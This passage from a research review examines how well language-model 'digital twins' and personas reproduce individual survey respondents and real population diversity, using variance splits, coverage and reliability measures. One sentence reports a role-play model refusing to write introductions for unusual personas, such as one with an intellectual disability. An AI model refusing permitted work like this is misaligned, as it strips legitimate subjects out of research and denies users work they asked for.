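| Item mean | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

The numbers in brackets already show the first split, between item mean and deviation. The average squared deviation in each round is 225, which is the variance that a simulation of individuals has to explain.

The next step splits the deviations into *stable signal*, which recurs when the same person answers again, and *noise*, which does not. Multiplying each first deviation by the matching second one and averaging the eight products gives the variance of the stable signal, because the noise in the two sets of answers is unrelated and cancels out. That average is 125 out of a total variance of 225, or 56 percent. This share is the *test-retest ceiling*, the most that any predictor could explain, because nothing known beforehand can predict the noise.

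The last step splits the stable signal in two. Some people give higher ratings than others whatever the question. In both rounds, Anna and Ben average 5 points above the item means, and Chris and Ellen average 5 points below. This general tendency is the *person signal*, with a variance of 25. The remaining variance of 100 is the *question-specific signal*, which the paper calls the person-by-item signal. It measures people's reactions to particular questions, such as Anna's enthusiasm for the sugar tax and dislike of Sunday shopping.

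The variance of 225 therefore consists of 25 for the person signal, 100 for the question-specific signal and 100 for noise. For real data, the researchers estimate these parts with a statistical model that also handles participants who answered different sets of questions.

### A score for deviations

Ahn and colleagues score a simulation by its *de-meaned R²*:

de-meaned R² = (correlation between d and d′)²

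Here d is a person's deviation, and d′ is the simulated answer minus the human item mean. The correlation is across all person-question pairs. The score is the share of the variance in d that d′ can predict.

A flat simulation that gives everyone the item mean predicts none of this variance. In the example, a simulation based only on each person's general tendency would answer 65 and 45 for both Anna and Ben, and 55 and 35 for both Chris and Ellen, and would score 11 percent. A simulation based on the whole stable signal would score 56 percent. Using people's first answers to predict their second answers would score only 31 percent, because the first answers also contain noise.

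The score is a squared correlation, which makes weak relationships look weaker. A score of 4.44 percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.21. The score also does not reflect the size of the simulated deviations, so a simulation that gets the pattern right but makes every deviation half as large as it should be is not penalized.

### The item mean wins four times

The table breaks down the item mean's lead over the models by data set and adds the de-meaned R².

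| Data and model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study, GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.28% |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.77% |
| SocSci210, Socrates | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.83% |

The models know something about individuals, since every de-meaned R² is above zero, and yet they are less accurate than a prediction that ignores the individual. A formula explains how both can be true. Suppose a simulation gets the average answer to a question right. If the human answers have standard deviation σ, the spread ratio is s and the correlation across people is r, then

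average squared error = σ² × (1 + s² − 2rs).

Predicting the item mean for everyone gives an average squared error of σ², so the simulation does better only if r is larger than s/2. Spreading the answers out increases the error unless the simulation also predicts fairly well who is above or below the average. The next table applies this rule to each data set, using the median spread ratio as s and the square root of the de-meaned R² as r. The result is approximate because the accuracy scores above use absolute rather than squared errors.

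| Data | Spread ratio | Correlation needed | Correlation reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| ANES | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| SocSci210 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The ANES is the most instructive case because GPT-3's answers varied almost exactly as much as people's, but the item mean was still more accurate. Checking the spread of answers would not have revealed this problem. The result rests on only four questions, and GPT-3 predicted 21 percent of the variance in ideology and 19 percent in party identification, each of which largely predicts the other, but only 5 percent in interest in politics and 0.05 percent in patriotism.

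In the other three data sets, the simulated answers varied too little and their distribution also had the wrong shape. The researchers compressed each question's human answers to match the average and spread of the model's, then checked whether they still leaned towards the same end of the scale. In the mega-study, the lean of the compressed answers correlated 0.75 with that of the originals, compared with 0.40 for the model's answers. Stretching the simulated answers would therefore not restore the human distribution.

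### How much of a person the models recover

Twin-2K-500 makes the other two splits possible because its participants answered 49 of the questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. The test-retest ceiling was 61.2 percent, so most of the differences between people on these questions are not noise.

The researchers then split the simulated answers in the same way and measured how much of each human part the matching simulated part predicted. For comparison, they did the same with each person's own earlier answer, which the twins never saw.

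| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered by the person's earlier answer | Recovered by the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Question-specific signal | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Noise | 38.8% | | |

The twins capture about a third of people's general tendency to give high or low ratings (the person signal) but only a tenth of their reactions to particular questions (the question-specific signal). The question-specific signal is about 8.5 times as large, and a company needs it to predict who will like a new product.

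The earlier answer is a benchmark rather than a competing method, because it exists only for questions somebody has already asked. It shows that there is a signal to find, even though a single noisy answer misses 42 percent of it.

In the mega-study, differences between people accounted for 5 percent of the variation in the size of the twins' errors, and differences between questions for 10 percent. The rest depended on the combination of person and question, or on noise. Leaving out the participants with the worst twins would therefore not reduce the errors much.

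### Richer personas, other models and a regression

The mega-study's 23 versions of its twins show how much the score depends on the persona. The next table covers four of these versions, all run on GPT-4.1 at temperature 0. The figures are percentages of the variance in people's deviations. The last two columns come from separate calculations, so they do not add up to the de-meaned R².

| Persona | De-meaned R² | Person signal recovered | Question-specific signal recovered |
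|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Demographics only | 2.19 | 0.00 | 3.11 |
| Summary of the full record | 2.50 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Full record | 4.44 | 1.55 | 4.31 |

The full-record persona scored twice as high as the demographic persona, but Peng and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two. Demographics alone recovered 3.11 of the 4.31 points of question-specific signal, and hundreds of further answers added only 1.2 points. The summary, which included personality scores and similar measures, recovered no more of this signal than demographics did.

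Changing the model made less difference than changing the persona. At the default temperature, the full persona scored 3.05 percent with GPT-4.1, 3.44 percent with DeepSeek, 3.14 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.81 percent with Gemini 3 Pro and 2.19 percent with GPT-5. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step raised its score to 3.86 percent at the default temperature but lowered it slightly at a temperature of 0. Centaur, which was trained to predict human behaviour, scored 0.20 percent with the summary persona. On Twin-2K-500, the seven other versions with the full set of participants scored between 3.87 and 6.21 percent.

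To test whether the records contain more information than the language models use, the researchers used the statistical model mentioned earlier, a ridge regression, which adds up weighted facts about a person and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. It predicted 9.00 percent of the variance in the mega-study and 15.35 percent in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models. The regression learned from other participants' answers and was still far below the ceiling, so a better model reading the same records might also miss most of what makes people differ. The comparison doesn't show how much of the failure comes from missing information and how much from poor use of it.

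### Fine-tuning restores spread and loses people

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reproduce participants' answers in Twin-2K-500 and then tested it on the mega-study, which was not part of the training. Ahn and colleagues compared it with the original model on the same 108,141 answers:

| Measure | GPT-4.1 | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread ratio | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Person signal recovered, in points | 1.55 | 2.22 |
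| Question-specific signal recovered, in points | 4.31 | 1.71 |
| De-meaned R² | 4.44% | 2.31% |
| Average gap between simulated and human item means, in points | 8.6 | 20.3 |

After fine-tuning, the twins differed from one another almost as much as people do, but most of the added variety did not match the people they were meant to simulate. The model also recovered less than half as much question-specific signal as before. A researcher who checked only the spread of answers would have called the training a success.

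This fine-tuned version's averages became much worse, so checking them would have exposed a problem. A problem would have been harder to catch in a second fine-tuned version, which software forced to reply in a fixed format. Its averages were about as close to the human ones as the untuned model's were, slightly worse by one measure and slightly better by another, but its de-meaned R² was only 1.85 percent, compared with 3.05 percent for the untuned model.

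Accuracy can also fail to show the loss. Toubia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 500 participants. The tuned model's accuracy was 69.6 percent, about two points below their best version, and its spread ratio rose from 0.58 to 0.72. But its de-meaned R² on the participants it covered was 0.89 percent, compared with 5.28 percent for the untuned twins. On the answers that both versions predicted, the tuned model recovered 5.16 points less of the question-specific signal, losing nearly all that the untuned version had recovered.

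Results on SocSci210 suggest that little of such training may carry over to new questions. Socrates was trained on 170 studies, with 40 held back, in two versions. The version trained to reproduce people's answers predicted 7.57 percent of the variance in deviations on the training studies, but 0.73 percent on the others. The version trained to prefer real answers over wrong ones fell from 3.65 to 1.83 percent. GPT-4o mini, which had no such training, scored 1.50 and 1.77 percent. The drops suggest that the training taught the model more about particular studies than about people, though a before-and-after comparison would need the untuned version of Socrates rather than GPT-4o mini.

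Fine-tuning does not always make a model worse at predicting individuals. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), two fine-tuned models predicted individuals better than their originals did, but only by 4.0 to 12.3 percent, compared with a 46 to 63 percent improvement in matching group distributions.

### What earlier studies checked

Ahn and colleagues searched for papers since January 2023 that propose, use or test language models as substitutes for people, and classified 77 of them. Sixteen were critical of the idea and 61 supported it. Nine of the 61 ran no experiments. The other 52 are the applied studies mentioned in the introduction, and 35 of those checked only averages or other group-level results.

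The researchers count a study as testing individuals only if it compares several simulated answers per person with that person's own answers. Argyle and colleagues compared simulated and reported votes person by person, but their study is among the 35 because each comparison used a single answer. The count therefore shows that few supporters tested whether a persona matches the same person across several questions, not that 35 teams ignored individuals.

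The 11 studies that checked the distribution did not always find a close match to human answers. In one of them, a replication of psychology and management experiments, the standard deviations of the simulated answers were 45 to 52 percent below the human ones. The review classified each paper by the main message of its abstract and conclusion, so a study could report such a gap and still count as supportive. Some papers were also added by hand because of their relevance, so the proportions describe this collection rather than the whole field.

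### How far the argument holds

Jia and colleagues object to baselines that have seen human answers. Their objection applies to the accuracy comparison but barely affects the de-meaned R², which does not compare the model with the item mean. Subtracting the model's own average for each question removes the penalty for getting the human average wrong, but this raises the mega-study score only from 4.44 to 5.70 percent.

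The ceiling is a weaker part of the estimate. It comes from 49 questions in Twin-2K-500, and the mega-study asked its questions only once. The researchers assumed the same 61.2 percent ceiling for the mega-study and estimated that the twins recovered 9 percent of the question-specific signal. If mega-study participants had been much less consistent, with a ceiling of 30 percent, the same 4.31 points would be about 26 percent of that signal, and the twins would still miss about three-quarters of it.

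The most serious qualification is that the results vary greatly with the kind of question. Twenty of the 49 questions concerned ten policies. Participants gave their own view of each policy and estimated what share of the public supports it. The next table shows percentages of the variance in people's deviations within each set of questions:

| Questions | Question-specific signal available | Recovered by the earlier answer | Recovered by the twin |
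|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
| Estimated public support for them | 33.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| The other 29 questions | 49.7 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

The twins recovered about a quarter of the signal in people's own policy views and less than a hundredth of it on the 29 other questions. The overall figure of a tenth thus averages moderate success and almost complete failure. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to the personas' contents, since a record of someone's party, ideology and personality is relevant to their policy views but is of little help in predicting their answers to unrelated questions. But in the mega-study, the twins' correlations were below average on political questions, which included attitudes towards people who donate to both parties.

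The four data sets also do not include the interview-based personas of Park and colleagues, which predicted individuals far better. Their interviews often contained or implied the answers, which fits the same explanation. Item-mean surrogacy therefore describes what happens when a persona has little to do with the question, and it does not prove that personas cannot simulate individuals accurately.

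Other teams have found the same pattern with different people and methods. *Answering the persona, not the person* simulated 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey on 15 attitude questions. It estimated the typical human answer for each person's combination of attributes, rather than one average for everybody. The answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with that typical answer, compared with 0.44 for the real people's own answers. With the matched person's answers, the models' answers correlated only 0.28 and 0.26. Perfectly predicting the typical answer for each profile would have given a correlation of about 0.44 with the matched person's answers, so the models predicted individuals less well than the profiles allowed.

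Jia and colleagues gave newer models the earlier answers of people in the Dutch panel and found that this improved the match to the group's answers much more than the match to each individual's. Compared with no personal information, their most detailed persona raised GPT-5.4's rate of exact matches from 47.8 to 53.1 percent and cut the distance from the human distribution of answers from 0.530 to 0.306. The simulations mostly failed to reproduce which people answered alike. When the researchers clustered the real and simulated people separately by similar answers, the agreement between the two clusterings was 0.011 or lower in 11 of 12 combinations of model and persona, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical.

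Personality tests give a similar result. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models predicted people's scores from text those people had written, and many models with a low average error were only giving scores close to typical ones. GPT-4 did better, but only on some traits.

Even a researcher who needs nothing but an average may need individual fidelity. Surveying a small number of people and adding many twins can make the estimate more precise, but the gain depends on how well the twins predict who deviates. At best, n human answers become worth

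n / (1 − R²)

answers, where R² is the share of the variance between people that the twins predict for that question. At the mega-study's 4.44 to 5.70 percent, 1,000 respondents plus any number of twins are worth at most about 1,050 or 1,060 respondents. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) tested such combinations and found that small human samples often produced no stable gain in precision, although the twins could reproduce the average effects of experiments.

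## Narrow populations and distorted differences between groups

Many simulations use invented people, so researchers cannot check each persona against a real person. They can still compare the simulated population with a real one to see whether it includes unusual people as well as typical ones and whether its groups differ by realistic amounts.

### Persona collapse

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) called it *persona collapse* when many different personas produce nearly the same behaviour. They began with 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, hobbies, political leaning and criminal record. They removed 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant, which left 1,144 personas. Each persona also had a low, neutral or high level of each of five personality traits.

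Eight language models, four of them trained specially for role-play, answered as each persona. They introduced themselves, responded to 131 moral dilemmas, and took a personality test, rating 44 statements from 1 to 5. The human reference for the test was the 2,058 Americans who had taken it for Twin-2K-500.

Each set of 44 ratings is a point in 44-dimensional space, and the distance between two points shows how differently two people answered. The researchers measured the shape of the cloud of points in three ways.

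*Coverage* is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person nearby:

coverage = (real people with a persona within distance r) / (all real people).

For each real person, r is the distance to their k-th nearest real neighbour, so it is small where people are common and large where they are rare. Coverage is low when the simulated people all fall in one part of the human range.

*Uniformity* shows whether the simulated people clump together. The researchers pick random places in the region that the personas occupy and measure the distance u from each place to the nearest persona. They also pick random personas and measure the distance w from each to its nearest neighbour. Then

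H = Σu / (Σu + Σw).

Randomly scattered points give an H of about 0.5. In a population with a few tight clumps, most places are far from any persona, so u is large, but each persona has a close neighbour, so w is small. If u averages 9 and w averages 1, H is 0.9. H falls towards 0 when the points are spaced evenly, as in a grid.

*Complexity* estimates in how many independent ways people differ. On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a flat sheet it quadruples the number, and in a solid it multiplies it by eight. The researchers estimate the number of dimensions around each point from the distances to its k nearest neighbours, where r₁ is the distance to the closest and r_k to the furthest:

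complexity = −1 / ( average of log(r_i / r_k) for i = 1 to k − 1 ).

This detects a failure that coverage misses. In one of the paper's illustrations, personas arranged along a single line are close to 89 percent of the real people, although the personas differ from one another in only one way.

| Population | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity | Match to assigned traits | Trait gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
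| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama 8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen 32B (role-play) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER 32B (role-play) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
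| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Seven of the eight populations were more clumped than the real one and had about half its complexity or less. MiniMax-M2-Her was the exception, with high complexity and an even scatter, but its personas came close to only 6 percent of the real people. Without the coverage measure, it would have looked like the best model. Its answers also matched the assigned traits poorly. Random answers would look much the same, because random noise varies in every direction. High complexity is therefore a good sign only if the variation is related to the personas.

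Coverage and complexity rose little as the samples grew from 50 to 1,100 personas, and the clumping got worse.

The personas were random combinations of attributes from several countries, while the human reference sample was American, so even a perfect simulation would not match it exactly. Xiao and colleagues argue that a more varied world population would be even harder to cover. In one check, they gave Qwen3 32B the profiles of the 2,058 real participants. Its answers still formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional map, while the real answers spread evenly. Such maps can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, so the check supports the result but does not quantify it. The study tested no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

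### Following the persona too closely

The last two columns of the table show how well each model followed the personality it was given. The match is a rank correlation between the assigned level of a trait (low, neutral or high) and the persona's score on it. The trait gap is Cohen's d, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

d = (mean of the high group − mean of the low group) / standard deviation within the groups.

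Every model with a match above 0.9 had a trait gap above 6. Xiao and colleagues compare this with personality differences between groups of people, which usually have a d of 0.1 to 0.5, and with a rule of thumb by which a d of 2 is "huge".

That comparison is too harsh because the high and low personas differ by definition in the trait being measured. A fairer benchmark is to sort real people by their own scores. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by a d of about 4.1. The models that followed their personas closely had gaps of 7.7 to 13.7, so they still exaggerated the difference roughly two to three times.

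A gap of 13.7 standard deviations also requires scores to vary very little within each group. On a scale from 1 to 5, two group means can differ by at most 4 points, so the standard deviation within the groups can be no more than about 0.3 points. Nearly everyone with a high level of a trait gets the same high score, so two simulated extraverts differ much less than two real ones do.

### Personality and moral questions give opposite results

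A model that did badly on one task could do well on another. CoSER-Llama 8B had the most clumped population on the personality test, where 84 percent of its answers were a 3, but it used more of the scale than any other model on the moral dilemmas. Qwen3 4B had the best coverage on the personality test but the narrowest answers on the moral dilemmas.

The researchers measured how fully a population uses a scale with

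effective options = 1 / Σ p(c)²,

where p(c) is the share of personas choosing option c. The result is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 5 if all five options are equally common. Real people used 3.69 options on the personality test. CoSER-Llama 8B used 1.36 there and 4.27 on the dilemmas, while Qwen3 4B used 2.98 and 1.20. On 17 of the 131 dilemmas, all of Qwen3 4B's personas gave the same rating.

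The study had no human answers to the dilemmas, so it cannot show which model answered them more like people do. It does show that a good result on one questionnaire is weak evidence of a good result on another.

On average, 89 percent of the self-introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86 percent its country, but only 30 percent mentioned age and 23 percent social class. The researchers searched for keywords, so they could have missed hints such as a job or a neighbourhood. HER 32B sometimes refused to write an introduction. It refused for a persona with an intellectual disability, and for an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness because the combination seemed contradictory. Such refusals remove unusual people from a simulated population before it answers any questions.

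### Answers that fit together too well

Psychologists usually measure a trait with several related questions, so they look at how a person's answers fit together. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) did this with a spring 2020 survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, which Šarkauskaitė had collected for a master's thesis. The survey has 68 questions on attitudes to change at work, engagement and job performance. They gave 37 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, eleven facts about each of 100 employees and had each model fill in the whole survey as that employee.

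Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, repeated the test with 47 language models, 11 of them newer, and 14 decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text. The next table compares the language models' answers with those of the real employees.

| Measure | All 263 employees | The 100 simulated employees' real answers | Median language model |
|---|---|---|---|
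| Average correlation between two questions | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Share of variation along one common direction | 28% | 33% | 49% |
| Reliability (Cronbach's α) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Spread ratio for single questions | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.54 |

*Cronbach's α* measures how consistently a set of k questions measures the same thing:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score).

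Cronbach's α rises when answers to different questions move together. Researchers normally want a high α, but the simulated answers were more consistent than real ones. About half of the variation in a typical simulated sample lay along a single dimension, roughly from positive to negative employees. A real employee may love the job and dislike a reorganisation, but the simulations contained too few people with such mixed views.

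Some of the survey's scales measure related but distinct things, such as energy at work and dedication to it. By a standard test, a third of the pairs of scales were too similar to tell apart in the human data, compared with two-thirds in the first audit's simulated data.

The excess consistency can create false findings. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė picked seven indirect effects, in which one attitude might influence an outcome through another, that were not detectable among the real employees. The models' pooled answers showed a significant effect for four of them. They also trained a formula on simulated answers to predict real employees' performance from their attitudes and engagement. Its average R² was −0.14, worse than predicting the mean for everyone, compared with 0.28 when the same formula was trained on other real employees.

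Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a related pattern in twins, some of which had much richer personas. The twins' answers to a personality test often grouped into the expected five traits. But more than half of the questions were linked to their trait with a different strength than in real people, often a greater one. A twin's score is therefore not directly comparable to a person's.

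### Telling simulated respondents from real ones

The first audit used a classifier trained to distinguish simulated employees from real ones. Its AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen simulated employee as more likely to be simulated than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Across the 37 models, the median AUC was 0.99 and the lowest was 0.97.

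The same classifier could not identify artificial respondents generated by a *Gaussian copula*, a statistical method that needs no language model. These respondents' answers to each question have the same distribution as real people's answers, and their answers to different questions are correlated in the same way. The classifier scored 0.39 on them, no better than guessing.

The copula had the advantage of learning from real answers to the same survey. A classifier also needs only one consistent difference to distinguish simulated answers from real ones. Here, real employees chose the ends of the scale for 27 percent of their answers, while the median language model did so for 3 percent. An AUC of 0.99 therefore means that the simulated answers differ consistently from real ones, even if each answer looks plausible by itself.

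Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also combined five comparisons, including comparisons of the distribution of answers and the correlations between them, into a single score from 0 to 1. The best language model scored 0.81. A copula trained only on the other 163 employees scored 0.82, and the real answers of the 100 employees the models simulated scored 0.89.

The sequel found that this combined score is too noisy to rank the best models against people. Scored against the 100 employees alone, a second sample of 100 real employees averaged 0.79, and the best language model reached 0.84. A model can match a population on a few summary statistics better than a second sample of real people does, while a classifier can still tell the model's respondents from real ones almost every time.

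These results come from one small survey in one country during the first COVID-19 lockdown. But they cover recent models from the largest developers, which the study of persona collapse did not.

### Misportrayed and flattened groups

Researchers worried early on that simulated members of social groups were caricatures. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defined caricature by two criteria. *Individuation* means the persona's text can be told apart from that of the model's default persona. *Exaggeration* means the text amplifies the features associated with that persona and topic. For example, a socialist gardener becomes a caricature if every answer about gardening turns to socialism. With GPT-4, caricature was most likely for political and marginalised groups, and for general, uncontroversial topics.

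Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four language models with people in a series of studies with 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities. Their paper, *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They found that the models *misportray* groups, giving answers that differ from what members say about themselves, and *flatten* them, making simulated members too much alike. They also warn that a prompt such as "answer as a woman" can *essentialise* an identity, treating it as if it determines what a person thinks.

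Flattening may be worse for some groups than others. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) found that ChatGPT portrayed members of socially subordinate groups as more alike than members of dominant ones.

For *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans of different racial groups to describe themselves, their average day, their values and their goals. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, all since replaced, answered the same questions as personas with the same demographics. The real participants in every group mostly used ordinary words such as "work", "people" and "time", while typical words for the simulated Hispanic personas included "heritage", "vibrant" and "abuela" (grandmother). The simulated texts were less varied in meaning than the real ones, and more cheerful. On a measure of positive emotion, the Hispanic personas scored 0.81 and the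 real Hispanic participants 0.48.

Some of this emphasis on race comes from the prompts, since a prompt that describes a persona only as Asian gives the model little else to write about. But race stayed prominent when the prompt also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status.

The problem also appears in survey answers. Hu and colleagues compared how well five leading models predicted the answers of a general population and of one group within it. Naming a group lowered every model's score, by 1.3 to 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. The loss was largest for groups defined by how religious they are (9.9 points) and by politics (5.0), and smallest for gender (1.2) and age (1.5). Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups disagree strongly, so the average loss on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

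### Too alike and too different at once

It may seem contradictory that simulated people vary too little while simulated groups differ too much. The split of variance into a part between groups and a part within them shows how both can happen. Suppose two equally large groups rate a policy from 0 to 100, and compare the real ratings with three simulations:

| | Real people | Narrow groups, correct gap | Narrow groups, exaggerated gap | Correct total spread, exaggerated gap |
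|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group means | 45 and 55 | 45 and 55 | 35 and 65 | 35 and 65 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 20 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Variance between groups | 25 | 25 | 225 | 225 |
| Variance within groups | 400 | 25 | 25 | 200 |
| Spread ratio for everyone | 1 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Share of variance due to group | 6% | 50% | 90% | 53% |

In real populations, most of the variance is usually within groups. A simulation can therefore triple the gap between groups and still have too little variance overall, as in the fourth column. In the last column, the exaggerated gap exactly makes up for the missing variance within groups, so the total spread is correct and a researcher who checked only the spread ratio would miss both errors.

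The column with the correct gap is distorted in a less obvious way. Group membership accounts for half of the variation between the simulated people, compared with 6 percent in reality, so anyone looking at the data would conclude that the population is sharply divided into two groups.

The Lithuanian audits come closest to this case. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one fact in each profile and had the models answer again. Changing whether the person was a manager moved the answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.46 between real managers and non-managers. Changing the level of education moved them by 0.33, against a real difference of 0.44 that rests on only 15 people with secondary education. Changing gender moved them by 0.06, and the real data showed no reliable difference. On average, the language models did not exaggerate these gaps.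 But their answers to single questions had only about half the spread of human answers. If the scale scores narrowed as much, the gap between managers and others would account for about four times as much of the variance as it does among real employees.

In the study of persona collapse, the personas varied in their moral judgements, but political identity explained at most 0.5 percent of the variance for any model.

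This result conflicts with the caricature findings less than it seems to. In each dilemma, the model judges whether the narrator or others are wrong in a conflict between individuals. People's politics may not matter much for such judgments either, but there were no human answers to check this against. The prompt also included an instruction to judge as an impartial observer, which discourages partisan answers. Caricature therefore depends on the question and the wording, so a finding about one kind of group or topic does not apply to all simulations. Stereotyping in digital twins likewise depended on what the personas contained.

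### Where the narrowing comes from

Language models are trained in two main stages, and researchers have blamed both. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict text. *Post-training* then turns it into a helpful assistant, partly by rewarding replies that people prefer. Wang and colleagues argue that misportrayal and flattening result from how models are trained, so newer models trained the same way will have the same problems.

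Hu and colleagues tested the effect of post-training more directly than other studies, by comparing 13 models before and after it. They sorted questions by how much people disagree, using *normalised entropy*, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the options are equally popular:

normalised entropy = −Σ p(k) log p(k) / log K,

where p(k) is the share of people choosing option k and K is the number of options. On questions where people mostly agree, post-training improved the predictions by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement rose, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. Across groups of questions sorted by entropy, the correlation between disagreement and gain was −0.94. Averaging many questions makes such a correlation much stronger than it would be for single questions.

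They then split the effect of post-training into two parts. The models became better at the task in general, probably because they followed instructions better, and this added 6.46 points. Their predictions also became more concentrated on a few options, which subtracted 1.74 points. Post-training therefore helped on average and was harmful mainly where variety matters most.

Their explanation uses a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

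D(P, Q) = Σ P(k) log( P(k) / Q(k) ).

Suppose 70 percent of people favour a policy and the model always answers "favor". Pre-training minimises the KL divergence D(people, model), which is infinite here because the model assigns zero probability to an answer that 30 percent of people gave. The model therefore has to keep rare answers. Reward training minimises D(model, target), where the target is the distribution of preferred replies. If the target is also split 70 to 30, always answering "favor" gives a divergence of only log(1/0.7), or about 0.36, so the penalty for ignoring the minority is small.

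The argument has a gap, because both measures are zero when the model matches its target exactly. Reward training narrows the answers only if the model does not reach an exact match, or if the preferred replies are less varied than people's opinions. Both are plausible, but the comparison of 13 models does not show which happens.

Hu and colleagues also measured each kind of model's answers differently, using whichever method suited it best. They read the probabilities of the answer options directly from models without post-training, and asked post-trained models to write out percentages. A model can describe correctly how a group's answers are split without reproducing that split in its replies, so actual personas could lose more variety than the models did in this test.

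Other evidence supports this explanation but does not settle the question. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, also attribute reduced diversity to the training that aligns models with human preferences. Xiao and colleagues found that extra training on role-play lowered coverage from 0.47 to 0.16 in a Llama model and from 0.64 to 0.56 in a Qwen model. Further reward training lowered the Qwen model's coverage to 0.38. But these models had all been through post-training already, so the results concern only additional training. Xiao and colleagues did not test models without post-training because such models cannot reliably follow a persona prompt.

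In the second Lithuanian audit, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one in eight of ten product lines, and in five of them by more than chance would explain. The typical spread ratio was 0.46 for the newer models and 0.56 for the older ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that post-training increasingly favours moderate answers, but say they did not test this. The difference in spread could also be due to chance, because it did not hold up after they corrected for making ten comparisons.

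Random sampling among likely replies is another possible cause, and the evidence on it is clearer. When 31 language models answered 20 times for each of 30 employees, the answers for each employee were nearly the same every time, with a median entropy of 0.32, compared with 1.36 for the answers of real employees as a group. The narrowness was already present in the models' probabilities before any reply was sampled.

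Decision models, by contrast, return broad probabilities, with a median entropy of 1.37. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė drew a random answer from these probabilities for each question, the distribution of answers came close to the human one for all 14 models. However, the match to the human pattern of correlations between questions weakened for every model, and by more than half for seven. Because the draws were independent, a simulated employee could be enthusiastic in one answer and hostile in the next. Archetypes that rely on independent random draws have the same weakness.

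Some narrowing would remain even with perfect training, because a short profile contains little information about a person. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a statistical formula on the profiles and answers of 163 employees and used it to predict the answers of the other 100. Its predictions were only 1.0 percent better than making the same prediction for everyone, based on how often the 163 had chosen each option.

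Under the error formula from the previous section, σ² × (1 + s² − 2rs), the error is smallest when the spread ratio s equals the correlation r between simulated and real answers. If a profile allows a correlation of only 0.2, the most accurate single guesses about people have a fifth of the human spread. A simulation with a more realistic spread must contain differences that its profiles do not support. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that language models invent such differences and exaggerate them, making each simulated employee too consistently positive or negative.

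## Whether more detail about a person helps

A profile of eleven facts predicts little about a person, so persona collections have added more detail. Nvidia's Nemotron Personas describes each invented person in 22 fields, and profiles in DeepPersona contain hundreds of attributes and run to nearly a megabyte of text. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, tested whether such detail makes simulations more faithful and concluded that it often makes them less faithful. Other teams found large gains. Much of the disagreement comes from the source of the detail, which can be a model's invention, demographic records or the person's own answers.

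### Detail that a model invents

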